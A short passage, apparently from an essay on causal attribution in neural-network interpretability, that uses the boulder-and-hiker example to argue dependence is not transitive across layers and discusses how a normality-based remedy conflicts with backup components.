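Moving from fine to coarse has a different risk. Mueller warns that dependence does not always carry over along a chain. For example, a boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the boulder does not save the hiker's life. Similarly, a swap at layer 7 may change a component at layer 9, and a swap of that component may change the answer, even though the swap at layer 7 does not. An investigator who wants to attribute the answer to an absence at layer 7 has to make the swap there and check whether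 the answer changes.

The remedy based on normality also conflicts with the treatment of backups. When p is 0 and k is 1, the backup's equation makes b equal to 1, so freezing b at 0 violates it. If we exclude such violations to keep verdicts stable, the modified definition can no longer use the contingency in which p counted as a cause.
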